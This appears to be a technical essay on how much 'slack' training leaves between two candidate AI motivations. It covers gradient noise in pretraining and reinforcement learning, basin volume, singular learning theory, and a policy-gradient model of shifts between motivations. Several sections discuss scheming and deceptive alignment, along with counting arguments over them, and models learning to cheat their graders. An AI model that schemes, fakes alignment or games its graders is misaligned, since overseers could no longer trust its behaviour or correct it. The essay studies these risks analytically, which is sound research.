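Larger models may agree more across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of larger models drift apart early in training and later slowly reconverge, while those of smaller models never reconverge. Even so, agreement was better on common words than on rare ones. In general, a new seed changes the starting parameters as well as the batches, so these results can't be attributed to minibatch noise alone. They do show that models with similar average predictions can still differ greatly in particular behaviours, and a motivation could well be one of those.

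Some evidence also suggests that noise does more than delay learning in single-pass training. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, predict that batch size changes how Adam's momentum settings affect the sharpness of the solution, and their single-pass pretraining experiments support the prediction qualitatively. By contrast, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that a simplified network learns the same features in the same order with or without noise, but notes that the conditions for a golden path still need clarifying. For now, the hypothesis describes average loss and average predictions in single-pass pretraining reasonably well, but whether it covers motivations is an open question.

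### Branched training on OLMo

Developers often use the gradient noise scale to estimate the critical batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, instead measured it directly in OLMo, a family of language models with public data and checkpoints. In their method, branched training, they start several copies from one checkpoint and give each a different batch size. They scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule for Adam. Each copy trains on two billion more tokens, and the critical batch size is the largest whose loss still matches that of the smaller batch sizes. Researchers could use the same design to compare two motivations from a shared checkpoint.

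In both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the 7B model it did not follow the same trend over training.

The usual noise scale comes from a fuller expression in the original theory by McCandlish and colleagues:

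tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

Here H is the Hessian, so the expression gives more weight to noise and signal in sharply curved directions. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and leaves tr(Σ)/|G|². The curvature in language models is far from uniform, and the theory also assumes plain SGD, whereas OLMo is trained with Adam.

The size of the discrepancy depends partly on how the critical batch size is defined. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, recorded the noise scale in 433 training runs and found that it underestimated the critical batch size for language and image-generation models and overestimated it for image classifiers. The shortfall for language models was much smaller than in OLMo. Aach and colleagues counted a batch size as critical when doubling it began to require more than 20 percent extra steps. Merrill and colleagues ask only whether the loss recovers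 within two billion tokens, which Aach and colleagues consider closer to a test for the largest batch size that doesn't break training.

The tolerance is the more serious problem for slack. Merrill and colleagues treat two losses as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01, a threshold they say they chose arbitrarily. That is ten times the loss gap of 0.001 in the earlier worked example, and their own results include meaningful differences below it. They trained one OLMo 1B model with a batch size that grew during the run and another with a constant small batch. The first model's loss was lower by 0.0166 after pretraining and by 0.0053 once the learning rate had fallen to zero, so the final models would count as equal under the branched-training criterion. A batch size that is "safe" by this criterion can therefore still change the loss by several times the gap between two motivations.

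### Noise in reinforcement learning

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report measurements from training a fairly large model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on mathematics problems with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each problem, the model writes a group of responses and a checker scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the group contributes nothing.

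Li and colleagues used eight responses per problem and between 64 and 4,096 problems per update, again scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. From 64 to 1,024 problems, the learning curves nearly coincided when plotted against the total number of responses. The model reached their target score on competition mathematics in 120 updates with 128 problems per update and in 15 updates with 1,024, using 122,880 responses in both cases. Averaging over more responses within an update worked about as well as averaging over more updates, as one would expect if much of the noise cancels over time. The two largest batch sizes needed 60 percent more responses.

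They also recorded the length of the gradient, which gives an indirect reading of the noise. The expected squared length of a gradient computed from B responses is

|G|² + tr(Σ)/B

When the noise term dominates, the length falls in proportion to 1/√B, a straight line with a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. Li and colleagues measured a slope of −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 problems. The curve flattened for the largest batches: doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 problems multiplied the median length by 0.823, compared with the 0.707 expected from pure noise.

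Squaring 0.823 and solving the formula gives a noise scale of about 3,700 problems, or 30,000 responses. With that noise scale, the formula predicts a slope of −0.46 over the lower range, close to the measured value. The estimate is crude because it uses median lengths and compares runs whose models had begun to differ. No single noise scale fits a second set of runs, which used PPO, an older algorithm. Their slope was −0.471 between 256 and 2,048 responses, but the next doubling reduced the length only to 0.905 of its previous value.

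The run with 128 problems uses 1,024 responses per update, as in the running example. If the noise scale is 30,000, the noise in each update is more than five times as large as the true gradient. The model still learned the task in 120 updates, so a model can evidently learn from a gradient that is smaller than the noise in a single update.

Li and colleagues note that models with matching scores may have learned different policies. Their experiment is closer to the loss-curve test of the golden path than to the comparison of predictions. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning counts as single-pass. The model writes fresh responses every time, but the training set contained only 4,853 problems, so 160,000 responses, at eight per problem on each pass, amount to about four passes.

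### Errors that larger batches cannot remove

Averaging reduces noise in the gradient but does not remove systematic error. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a comparison of GRPO with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. It uses these predictions to evaluate individual steps without waiting for the final result, which usually reduces noise. If the predictions are wrong, however, they can make the average gradient differ from the true one.

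Wei and colleagues measure the tilt by the alignment c, the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average gradient and the true gradient. With a noise scale ν and a batch of B responses, the expected cosine for a single update is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch shrinks ν/B but cannot raise the cosine above c. For a GRPO update with c = 1 and the rough noise scale from the runs by Li and colleagues, the cosine at 1,024 responses is about 0.18, so the update points almost 80 degrees away from the true gradient. An infinite batch would correct that entirely. But if c were 0.9, no batch size would bring the average update closer than about 26 degrees to the true gradient.

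The theory predicts that PPO will lead GRPO at small batch sizes and lose that lead as batches grow. The results of more than 1,200 training runs mostly matched this prediction. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and 4,096. On longer command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048.

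Wei and colleagues measured gradients only in simulated control tasks, where they could run about two million trials to estimate the true gradient. In a simulated running robot, PPO's estimates aligned less closely with the true gradient than GRPO's at every checkpoint compared, and they tilted further from it during training when PPO relied heavily on its critic. The language-model runs are consistent with the same explanation, but they are weaker evidence for it because they used different updates and optimizers.

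A bias of this sort could matter more for motivations than noise does. Suppose the critic slightly overvalues the half-finished work that the worse motivation in the running example tends to produce. If the error exceeds 0.001 in reward, training will favour that motivation, and a larger batch will make it do so more reliably. Dropping the critic doesn't remove every distortion. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it gives extra weight to problems on which they vary little, so the gap that drives training can differ from the gap in average reward.

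### Comparing the two stages

Carlsmith guessed that pretraining has less slack than reinforcement learning, and the noise measurements give this some support. In the language models that Aach and colleagues trained, the noise scale ended between half a million and a million tokens. The small-batch OLMo run used 4.2 million tokens per update. If its noise scale was similar, the squared noise was at most about a quarter of the squared signal. In the GRPO run with 1,024 responses, the squared noise was roughly 29 times the squared signal. The OLMo run also had about 145,000 updates in which a small gap could build up, while GRPO reached its target in 120.

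The learning rate peaked at about 0.00057 in OLMo and was 0.000001 in the GRPO run, so the GRPO run may have had the lower effective temperature despite its noisier updates. But its 120 small steps probably did not bring it to equilibrium. In such a short run, slack probably comes mostly from lack of time, and a much longer run could leave less of it. That would reconcile Carlsmith's guess with the more recent complaint that heavy reinforcement learning leaves models no slack.

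Noise also varies within reinforcement learning. In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, GRPO's noise scale for the running robot rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task grew from 5 actions to 200. Agents that take hundreds of steps before receiving a reward may have much noisier updates than a model solving mathematics problems. The noise scale can also change during a run. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) found that it rose in Atari-playing agents as their behaviour settled.

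### Noise along one direction

None of these experiments measured the noise along the direction that separates two motivations, and that direction could be much noisier or much quieter than other directions.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, 2026) shows how unevenly different directions can affect the loss. Dang raised the batch size sixteenfold partway through pretraining a language model, which opened a loss gap. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the most sharply curved 0.001 percent of directions closed up to 59.5 percent of that gap over the next 8 percent of training. Keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped. Two motivations with almost equal losses may well differ along a flat direction, and an experiment that tracks only the loss would then barely detect the difference.

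*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise in OLMo models grows with distance from the starting parameters, so two candidate motivations at different distances could be subject to different amounts of noise.

A measurement from reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how many responses are needed to estimate a gradient's direction. *GradAlign* (2026) scores each training problem by the cosine between its gradient and the gradient on a separate validation set, which measures how closely the problem's update aligns with the direction that improves validation performance. To test how repeatable the scores were, the experimenters calculated them twice from independent responses by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Li and colleagues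 used eight responses per problem in each update, which was enough to train the model but probably far too few to estimate the direction of a single problem's gradient.

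## Basin volume as a measure of slack

The second proposed measure of slack, basin volume, builds on the flatter valley's advantage in the two-valley formula. On this view, training first narrows the possible models to those whose loss is within some tolerance of the best, and this tolerance is the slack. Training then tends to end at the candidate with the largest basin volume, meaning the one that fills the most of the remaining parameter space.

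In the running example, a tolerance of 0.01 in average reward would admit both candidates. If the worse one took up a thousand times as much volume, training would produce it a thousand times as often. A tolerance of 0.0005 would admit only the better one, and volume would no longer matter. Real training has no sharp cutoff, so the proposal needs a rule for how much extra volume offsets a given increase in loss, which Bayesian statistics provides.

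### Trading volume against loss

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, and reweights it as data arrive. If a setting has an average loss of L nats (natural-log units) per sample, n samples multiply its weight by e^(−nL). The chance of drawing a model from a region is proportional to the total weight of the settings in that region. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) applies this to local minima: the probability that a Bayesian sampler ends up in a given minimum is proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which depends on both its depth and its width.

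To find the total weight we need V(c), the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most c above the solution's. As c shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of c:

V(c) ∝ c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises as x² in some direction, the range of x that keeps the loss within the tolerance c is proportional to √c, so that direction adds 1/2 to λ. A direction where the loss rises as x⁴ adds 1/4, and a perfectly flat direction adds nothing. A solution with N ordinary curved directions has λ = N/2. A lower λ means fewer parameters need precise values.

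After n samples, settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the solution's have lost most of their weight. The volume that still counts is therefore about n^(−λ), and the total weight is about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

The candidate with the lower free energy is more probable, and the odds in its favor are e raised to the difference in free energy. The free energy formula holds for large n and leaves out smaller terms. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many flat directions.

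Suppose candidate A's loss is lower by 0.001 per sample but its λ is higher by 10, which is equivalent to fixing 20 more ordinary parameters. A gains 0.001n from its better fit and loses 10 log n from its smaller volume. The gain and the loss are equal when n = 10,000 log n, at about 117,000 samples.

| Samples | A's gain from fit (nats) | A's penalty from volume (nats) | More probable candidate |
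|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | B, by e⁸² |
| 50,000 | 50 | 108 | B, by e⁵⁸ |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | about even |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122 | A, by e⁷⁸ |

The odds change abruptly, from 20 to 1 for B about 3,300 samples before the crossover to 20 to 1 for A about 3,300 samples after it. The smaller terms can shift the crossover, but not by much in this case. If B's volume were a further million times larger at every tolerance, the crossover would come about 15,000 samples later.

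The Boltzmann distribution has the same form, with 1/T in place of n, so an effective temperature of 0.0001 corresponds to 10,000 samples. At that temperature, a loss gap of 0.001 gave odds of 22,000 to 1 when the valleys were equally wide, but if the lower-loss valley's λ were higher by 10, the odds would overwhelmingly favor the other valley. The formula doesn't apply directly to the running example, because an average reward is not a log-probability of fixed data. However, an extension to reinforcement learning replaces the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average reward.

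### Estimating the volume around a trained network

The local learning coefficient λ describes how fast volume shrinks, but two candidates with the same λ can have very different volumes. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) try to estimate the volume itself in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*.

To measure basin volume, we first choose a trained network as the anchor and define a neighbourhood of networks that behave like it. We compare their behaviour using the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities departs from another. We move away from the anchor in a straight line and stop when the average divergence reaches a threshold, usually 0.01 nats. The neighbourhood contains every network we can reach along such lines before stopping. This definition depends only on behaviour, so it requires no correct answers and works even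 when the anchor is far from a minimum of the loss.

The neighbourhood's ordinary volume can be infinite. In a set of small images of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the output. Scherlis and Belrose instead measure volume with the probability distribution used to set the network's starting parameters, so the local volume is the probability that a freshly initialized network would fall in the neighbourhood.

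The next step is to pick random directions and use a binary search to find the distance r to the edge in each. In N dimensions, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^N. For the weighted volume, the calculation adds up the starting distribution's density along each line. The average over the sampled directions is correct in expectation but almost always far too small, because r is raised to such a high power that a few rare directions dominate. With 31 million parameters, a direction in which the edge is 1 percent farther away counts about 10^134,000 times as much.

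An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 10, illustrates why random sampling misses those directions. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit the distance from the center to the surface to about 1.4. A ball with the same volume would have a radius of about 3.2, so the typical sample underestimates the volume by a factor of about 10^352.

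To correct for this, Scherlis and Belrose stretch the random directions towards those that seem flat, then divide out the resulting bias. They can identify these directions using Adam's running average of each parameter's squared gradient, since parameters with small gradients probably lie along flatter directions. The corrected estimate is still likely to be too low, but the chance of it being too high by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. So when two ways of stretching give different estimates, the larger is the better one.

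For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000. Slack depends on the difference between two such numbers, which is much harder to measure. An error of one part in a million in this exponent is 360 orders of magnitude, or 829 nats. By the free-energy formula, a loss gap of 0.001 would need 829,000 samples to outweigh that error. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth. A cruder check, which researchers have tried on fine-tuned models, is to perturb two models at random and see which model's loss rises faster.

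Scherlis and Belrose's results also can't supply the λ in the formula. When they varied the threshold for Pythia, the volume changed at a rate of N/2, as expected if every direction curves quadratically. Estimates of λ based on the training loss are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference comes from using KL divergence, or from the starting distribution, which limits how much a flat direction can contribute.

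### Volume during training and in overfitted networks

The negative logarithm of the local volume can also measure how much information a network contains, since a behaviour that few parameter settings produce takes more information to specify. The volume should fall as a network learns, and in Pythia 31M it did, rapidly at first and then smoothly and roughly exponentially.

The comparison most relevant to slack used two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally. The other was "poisoned" with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images, so it fitted its normal training data but generalized badly. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the correction for wide directions. This was still true when Scherlis and Belrose measured divergence only on the clean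 training images, where the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable.

This is encouraging, because a measure of slack has to separate candidates that behave alike in training. But for much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison term had been slowing its learning until then. A larger volume can therefore mean that a network has learned less, so a fair comparison needs two candidates at a similar level of skill. The poisoned network also needed a special loss to push it into its bad behaviour, and two motivations that arise in normal training may differ much less in volume.

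### Does SGD sample by volume?

Scherlis and Belrose split the odds between two regions into two parts:

log odds of A over B = log (volume of A / volume of B) + log (density in A / density in B)

Density here means how much training has raised the probability of an average point in the region, compared with the starting distribution. The equation is true by definition. The volume hypothesis adds the claim that the volume term matters more than the density term when both regions have a low training loss. If the regions differ significantly in loss, a good optimizer will make the density term very large, and volume alone no longer predicts the outcome.

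The best-known evidence in favour comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues' *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same two-class task, each from a new random start, and stopped each copy once it classified every training example correctly. They recorded the labels each copy gave to a set of test examples, and treated each distinct list of labels as a different function. They compared how often SGD found each function with its Bayesian probability, which is the probability that random parameters produce that function, given that they fit the training data.

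The two probabilities correlated closely across several kinds of network, several optimizers, and tasks that included images and film reviews. The Bayesian probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD nearly always found one of the very few functions with the highest values. Changing the optimizer or the batch size had smaller but measurable effects. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier found similar agreement for two variants of SGD on simple logical functions.

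Mingard and colleagues estimated the Bayesian probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Every function they compared had zero classification error on the training data, so there was no loss gap in the sense that matters here. Their result supports using volume as a guide to which of two perfect fits SGD will find, as with the two models that collect gold coins. They didn't test how much volume a candidate needs to make up for a slightly worse score.

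Later experiments drew random parameters directly, and their results seemed to conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) recount the dispute in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew random networks until one fitted the training data, and reported that these networks generalized about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed that result to poor initialization and the way the loss was normalized. In their own tests, with at most 32 training examples, random networks did worse than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular physics on larger datasets and often found that volume was greatest at test scores at least as good as SGD's, although in one case the effect vanished in very wide networks.

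Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used small image classifiers whose weights are all +1 or −1, so volume is a count of networks. There are too many networks to list, so they estimated the counts with a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. The amount of steering needed to even out the visits gives an estimate of how many networks have each combination. With training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, SGD's advantage over a randomly chosen network that fits the training data perfectly generally shrank as the data grew.

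So volume may predict the outcome better when there is more data, though an experiment with 600 images and one-bit weights is very different from training a language model. The comparison also uses overall test accuracy, and two models with the same accuracy can have different motives.

SGD also clearly departs from what volume would predict in some simple cases. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes simulations with one or two parameters. In one, a sharp minimum sits beside a flatter one, and at a high enough learning rate nearly all the runs crossed to the flatter one, as the Bayesian account predicts. But when both minima were unusually flat, no run crossed. In another, a line of minima leads to a single flatter point, where Bayesian sampling would eventually concentrate. When the line itself was flat enough, the runs stopped as soon as they reached it, even though there was no barrier.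 Gradient noise fades in flat directions in these models, so SGD can stop before it reaches a candidate, even one with a large volume.

Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training draws parameters strictly by volume, partly because uneven gradient noise distorts the distribution within a basin. They think it more plausible that volume governs which basin training reaches. Slack requires only this weaker claim, but none of these experiments tests it for two candidates with a known loss gap.

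### Changing the parameters or the starting point

Volume also depends on how a network encodes its behaviour. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a number s could have one of two behaviours, with s either within 0.01 of 0 or within 0.01 of 1. If the parameter w is s itself, each behaviour occupies a range of w of width 0.02. If the model instead computes s as w³, the first occupies a range of about 0.43 and the second about 0.0067, so their volumes differ by a factor of about 65.

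This objection would be fatal if we had to choose the parameters arbitrarily, but a real training run has a definite architecture and starting distribution, and we can measure volume in those terms. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasonable changes to the starting distribution made little difference to the probability of each function, at least for one common type of network. The choice of optimizer may matter more. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam, by rescaling the gradient, partly undoes the advantage the architecture gives simple functions.

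The starting point is a bigger problem for the later stages of training, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, not from random parameters. A candidate could fill a huge share of the original parameter space, nearly all of it far from the pretrained model. For these runs we would want to measure each candidate's volume under a distribution centred on the pretrained model, and the width we chose for that distribution could change the answer.

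### One motivation in many places

The estimator measures one neighbourhood around one trained network, but a motivation probably corresponds to many neighbourhoods. Some are trivial copies, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of 64 units has about 10^89 such equivalent arrangements. These copies mostly cancel when both candidates use the same architecture. But a model could also seek approval through many different internal mechanisms, and there is no reason to expect both candidates to have equally many. The relevant quantity is the total volume of all these neighbourhoods, and we only have the networks that training happened to reach. A neighbourhood built from straight lines also leaves out the rest of a curved valley, even if the model's behaviour is constant along it.

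A single neighbourhood can also be too broad, because an average divergence, like an average distance between predictions, can hide rare disagreements. If the gold-coin model and the gold-things model differ by 5 nats on one input in a thousand, their average divergence is 0.005 nats, below the usual threshold of 0.01, and the estimator could count them as the same model. For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose averaged over 20 passages of text, about 11,000 tokens, which could easily contain no informative case. They suggest measuring divergence on a narrow set of inputs for some purposes. To measure slack, that set would have to include situations in which the two candidates act differently, so we would need to identify those situations first.

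### Counting arguments for scheming

Some well-known arguments about scheming compare volumes without measuring them. Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, imagines drawing a random model from all those that optimize for the training objective. Very few goals are identical to that objective, and few reliably point to it. But a model with almost any other goal might pursue the training objective as a means to its own ends, so the random model is probably deceptive. Xu expects the same from SGD by default, unless SGD systematically favours the other two kinds of model.

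The weak step in the argument is inferring what a trained model is like from what a random model is like. "Random model" also has no definite meaning until we choose a distribution. Treating every goal as equally likely amounts to counting goals, while drawing parameters from the starting distribution measures volume. Xu also argues from the path of training that once a model's goal matches the intended one in 99 percent of cases, correcting the rest improves its training performance only slightly, while learning more about the training process continues to help.

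Carlsmith uses the term "strict counting argument" for the inference that training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible models are schemers. He doesn't accept it as it stands, because it assumes that SGD is equally likely to pick any individual model, and the classes may differ in ways that matter to training. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't conclude that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Carlsmith gives more weight to the "hazy counting argument", which is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training avoids them.

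Carlsmith also shows how quickly training might overcome a large count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, a ratio he says he made up, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the range of possibilities. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the advantage, and a run may have more than a million. The free-energy formula gives a similar result if we treat the count as a ratio of volumes. A factor of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69 nats, which a loss gap of 0.001 would offset after about 69,000 samples.

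The most direct criticism of counting arguments came from Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Nora Belrose also co-developed the volume estimator. The paper constructs a parallel argument that neural networks should always overfit. Its example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. About 10^430,000,000 functions get those 992 right and answer the rest in any way at all, and almost none of them can add. Yet trained networks do generalize to new problems, so SGD can't be choosing uniformly among the functions that fit.

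Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random.

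A more specific diagnosis from the discussion of the essay is that the overfitting argument counts functions, while training moves through parameters. A simple function usually has far more parameter settings than a complicated one, so the many functions that overfit can still take up little parameter space. The poisoned classifier is consistent with this. Counting goals has the same problem, because a million possible schemer goals could together occupy less volume than one goal that is easy for the network to represent.

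Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments himself, replied that his were always about parameter settings or programs, and that such arguments correctly predict generalization. Another commenter noted that counting and simplicity are then the same argument, because a short program leaves more bits free to take any value. This defends counting as a method but doesn't establish the argument's conclusion, since Hubinger also acknowledged that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do the count.

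Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had seen the evidence. He accepted that we now know SGD has some bias against overfitting, but to conclude that it is also biased against schemers, we need to identify the bias and show that it applies to them. If the bias is towards simplicity, for example, it might favour schemers. Belrose and Pope think the known biases work against schemers, partly because a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues, whereas networks tend to learn functions that change gradually. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at 0.1 percent or less.

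Both sides could in principle cite measured volumes. Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimators like theirs will eventually help detect scheming. Comparing the two classes would require examples of each with similar skill, inputs on which they differ, and a way to add up the volumes of regions that no training run has visited.

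## The number of updates that separate two candidates

The third measure counts effective updates, which are those whose data distinguish the candidate motivations. Only these updates can shift influence from one candidate to another, so much of a long run may not affect which motivation the model ends up with. For example, a million updates on gold coins alone would not favour a love of coins over a love of gold.

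Reinforcement learning adds a second condition. The model generates its own data, so it has to try both behaviours before the rewards can favour one of them. For example, a model that never reaches for a gold cupcake learns nothing about cupcakes, even if the environment is full of them.

### Selection through behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris describe this process in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). Their unit of analysis is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that affects what it does. It can be as broad as wanting reward or as narrow as wanting every opening bracket to have a closing one. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions depend on it. One way to measure this, they suggest, is to disable the pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and calculate the KL divergence between the new and old action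 probabilities.

A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that training rewards. Its final influence also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which cover every factor except selection on behaviour, such as habits from pretraining or a bias towards simple or fast computations. They compare this process to Bayesian inference, with selection as the evidence. Enough selection eventually outweighs some of these priors, including the habits from pretraining. The number of effective updates measures how much of this evidence a run has provided about one pair of candidates.

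Training may provide no evidence to separate two candidates even when the reward gap between them is large. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without picking up certain ways of cheating their graders because they never tried them. A cheat that would earn full reward has no effect on training until the model samples it. A model that is penalized a few times for a crude cheat may also never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. Mallen and Shlegeris find this sort of path dependence somewhat plausible, and accept that their theoretical model would be of little help if it dominated.

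In 2026 Mallen added that the model's most important omission is the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of its motivations. He also expects motivations to keep changing after training, through something like cultural evolution, as AIs acquire better memory and communicate more with one another. A count of training updates can't account for either process.

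### A gate between two motivations

Suppose that for each response the model acts on motivation A with probability p and on motivation B otherwise. Here p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single adjustable number called a logit. Training can change z but not A or B. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of setup with any number of fixed behaviours.

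The simplest policy-gradient update raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline b, usually the average reward. If the response reveals which motivation produced it, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for A and −p for B. Let r_A and r_B be the average rewards of the two motivations and Δ the gap between them. The average gradient is then

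p(1 − p)(r_A − b) − (1 − p)p(r_B − b) = p(1 − p)Δ

so one update with learning rate η moves z by ηp(1 − p)Δ on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same expression for a choice between good and bad answers. The factor p(1 − p) appears because both motivations have to be sampled. It is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes as either motivation becomes rare.

Now for the noise. If rewards have standard deviation σ and the gap is small, the variance of a single response's gradient is about σ²[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²], which simplifies to σ²p(1 − p). Averaging over B responses gives each update a random kick with standard deviation ησ√(p(1 − p)/B). After n updates the drift has grown n times and the noise √n times, so they are equal when

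n = σ² / (BΔ²p(1 − p))

In the running example, σ is 0.5, B is 1,024 and Δ is 0.001. Drift equals noise after about 980 updates at p = 0.5 and about 25,000 at p = 0.01. When drift equals noise, there is an 84 percent chance that the gate has moved towards the better motivation. In a run of 120 updates, like the GRPO run on mathematics problems, the chance would be only 64 percent, starting from p = 0.5. If Δ were ten times larger, drift would equal noise after a hundredth as many updates.

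The 980 updates are four times the number in the simple per-batch comparison, where the gap reaches one standard error after about 245. The gate takes longer because it compares the two halves of each batch, and the difference between two half-batch averages is twice as noisy as the average of the whole batch. At p = 0.5 the comparison takes about a million responses regardless of batch size, which only determines how many updates they are divided into.

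We weight each update by 4p(1 − p), so an update at p = 0.5 counts as one effective update. At p = 0.01 the weight is about 0.04, so 25,000 updates count as much as 990 at p = 0.5.

These estimates hold p fixed and concern only whether the gate's movement has a reliable direction. Completing the shift is a different matter. The learning rate cancels out of n, because it scales drift and noise equally, but it determines how far the gate moves. At η = 1, 980 updates from p = 0.5 would raise p only to about 0.56. To find how long the whole shift takes on drift alone, we let p change and add up 1/(ηp(1 − p)Δ) over the range of z:

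| Starting p | Weight of an update | Updates until drift equals noise, p fixed | Updates to reach p = 0.99 on drift alone, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 980 | 108,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 2,700 | 121,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 25,000 | 216,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 240,000 | 1.1 million |

Doubling η halves the numbers in the last column. Under plain SGD, η is the learning rate a developer sets multiplied by the squared length of the gradient of z with respect to the network's parameters. That squared length depends on how easily small parameter changes can shift the model from one motivation to the other.

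Grading errors also affect the number of updates needed. Rad and colleagues study graders that sometimes pass wrong answers and fail right ones. If A's advantage is that it is correct slightly more often, random grading errors multiply the reward gap by J, the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. With J = 0.5, the shift takes twice as long and needs about four times as many updates to stand out from the noise. Errors that favour one motivation can reverse the sign of the gap, in which case more updates make the wrong outcome more certain.

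### One task in a thousand

Usually either motivation could have produced a given response, though the calculation so far has assumed that we can tell which one did. The derivative with respect to z is then the probability that A produced the response, given its content, minus p. If both motivations were equally likely to produce the response, the derivative is zero, so the response adds neither drift nor noise to the gate, however much reward it earns.

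The noise therefore depends on how the gap of 0.001 is spread over the tasks. In the gold-cupcake case, all of it comes from one task in a thousand, on which A earns 1 and B earns 0. If every response in the batch answers a different task, an update contains about one informative response. At p = 0.5 this response pushes the gate towards A whichever motivation produced it, because A's success scores above the baseline and B's failure scores below it. The direction is therefore clear after about one update instead of 980. Concentrating the gap in a few tasks doesn't change the average push, though, so the shift still takes 108,000 updates at η = 1.

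GRPO learns from a group of attempts at a problem only if their rewards differ. Each update uses 128 problems with eight attempts at each, and an informative problem comes up about once every eight updates. If the model is equally likely to show either behaviour (p = 0.5), the group for that problem almost always contains both. If one behaviour appears in only 1 percent of attempts (p = 0.01), the group contains both 8 percent of the time, so a useful group appears about once in a hundred updates.

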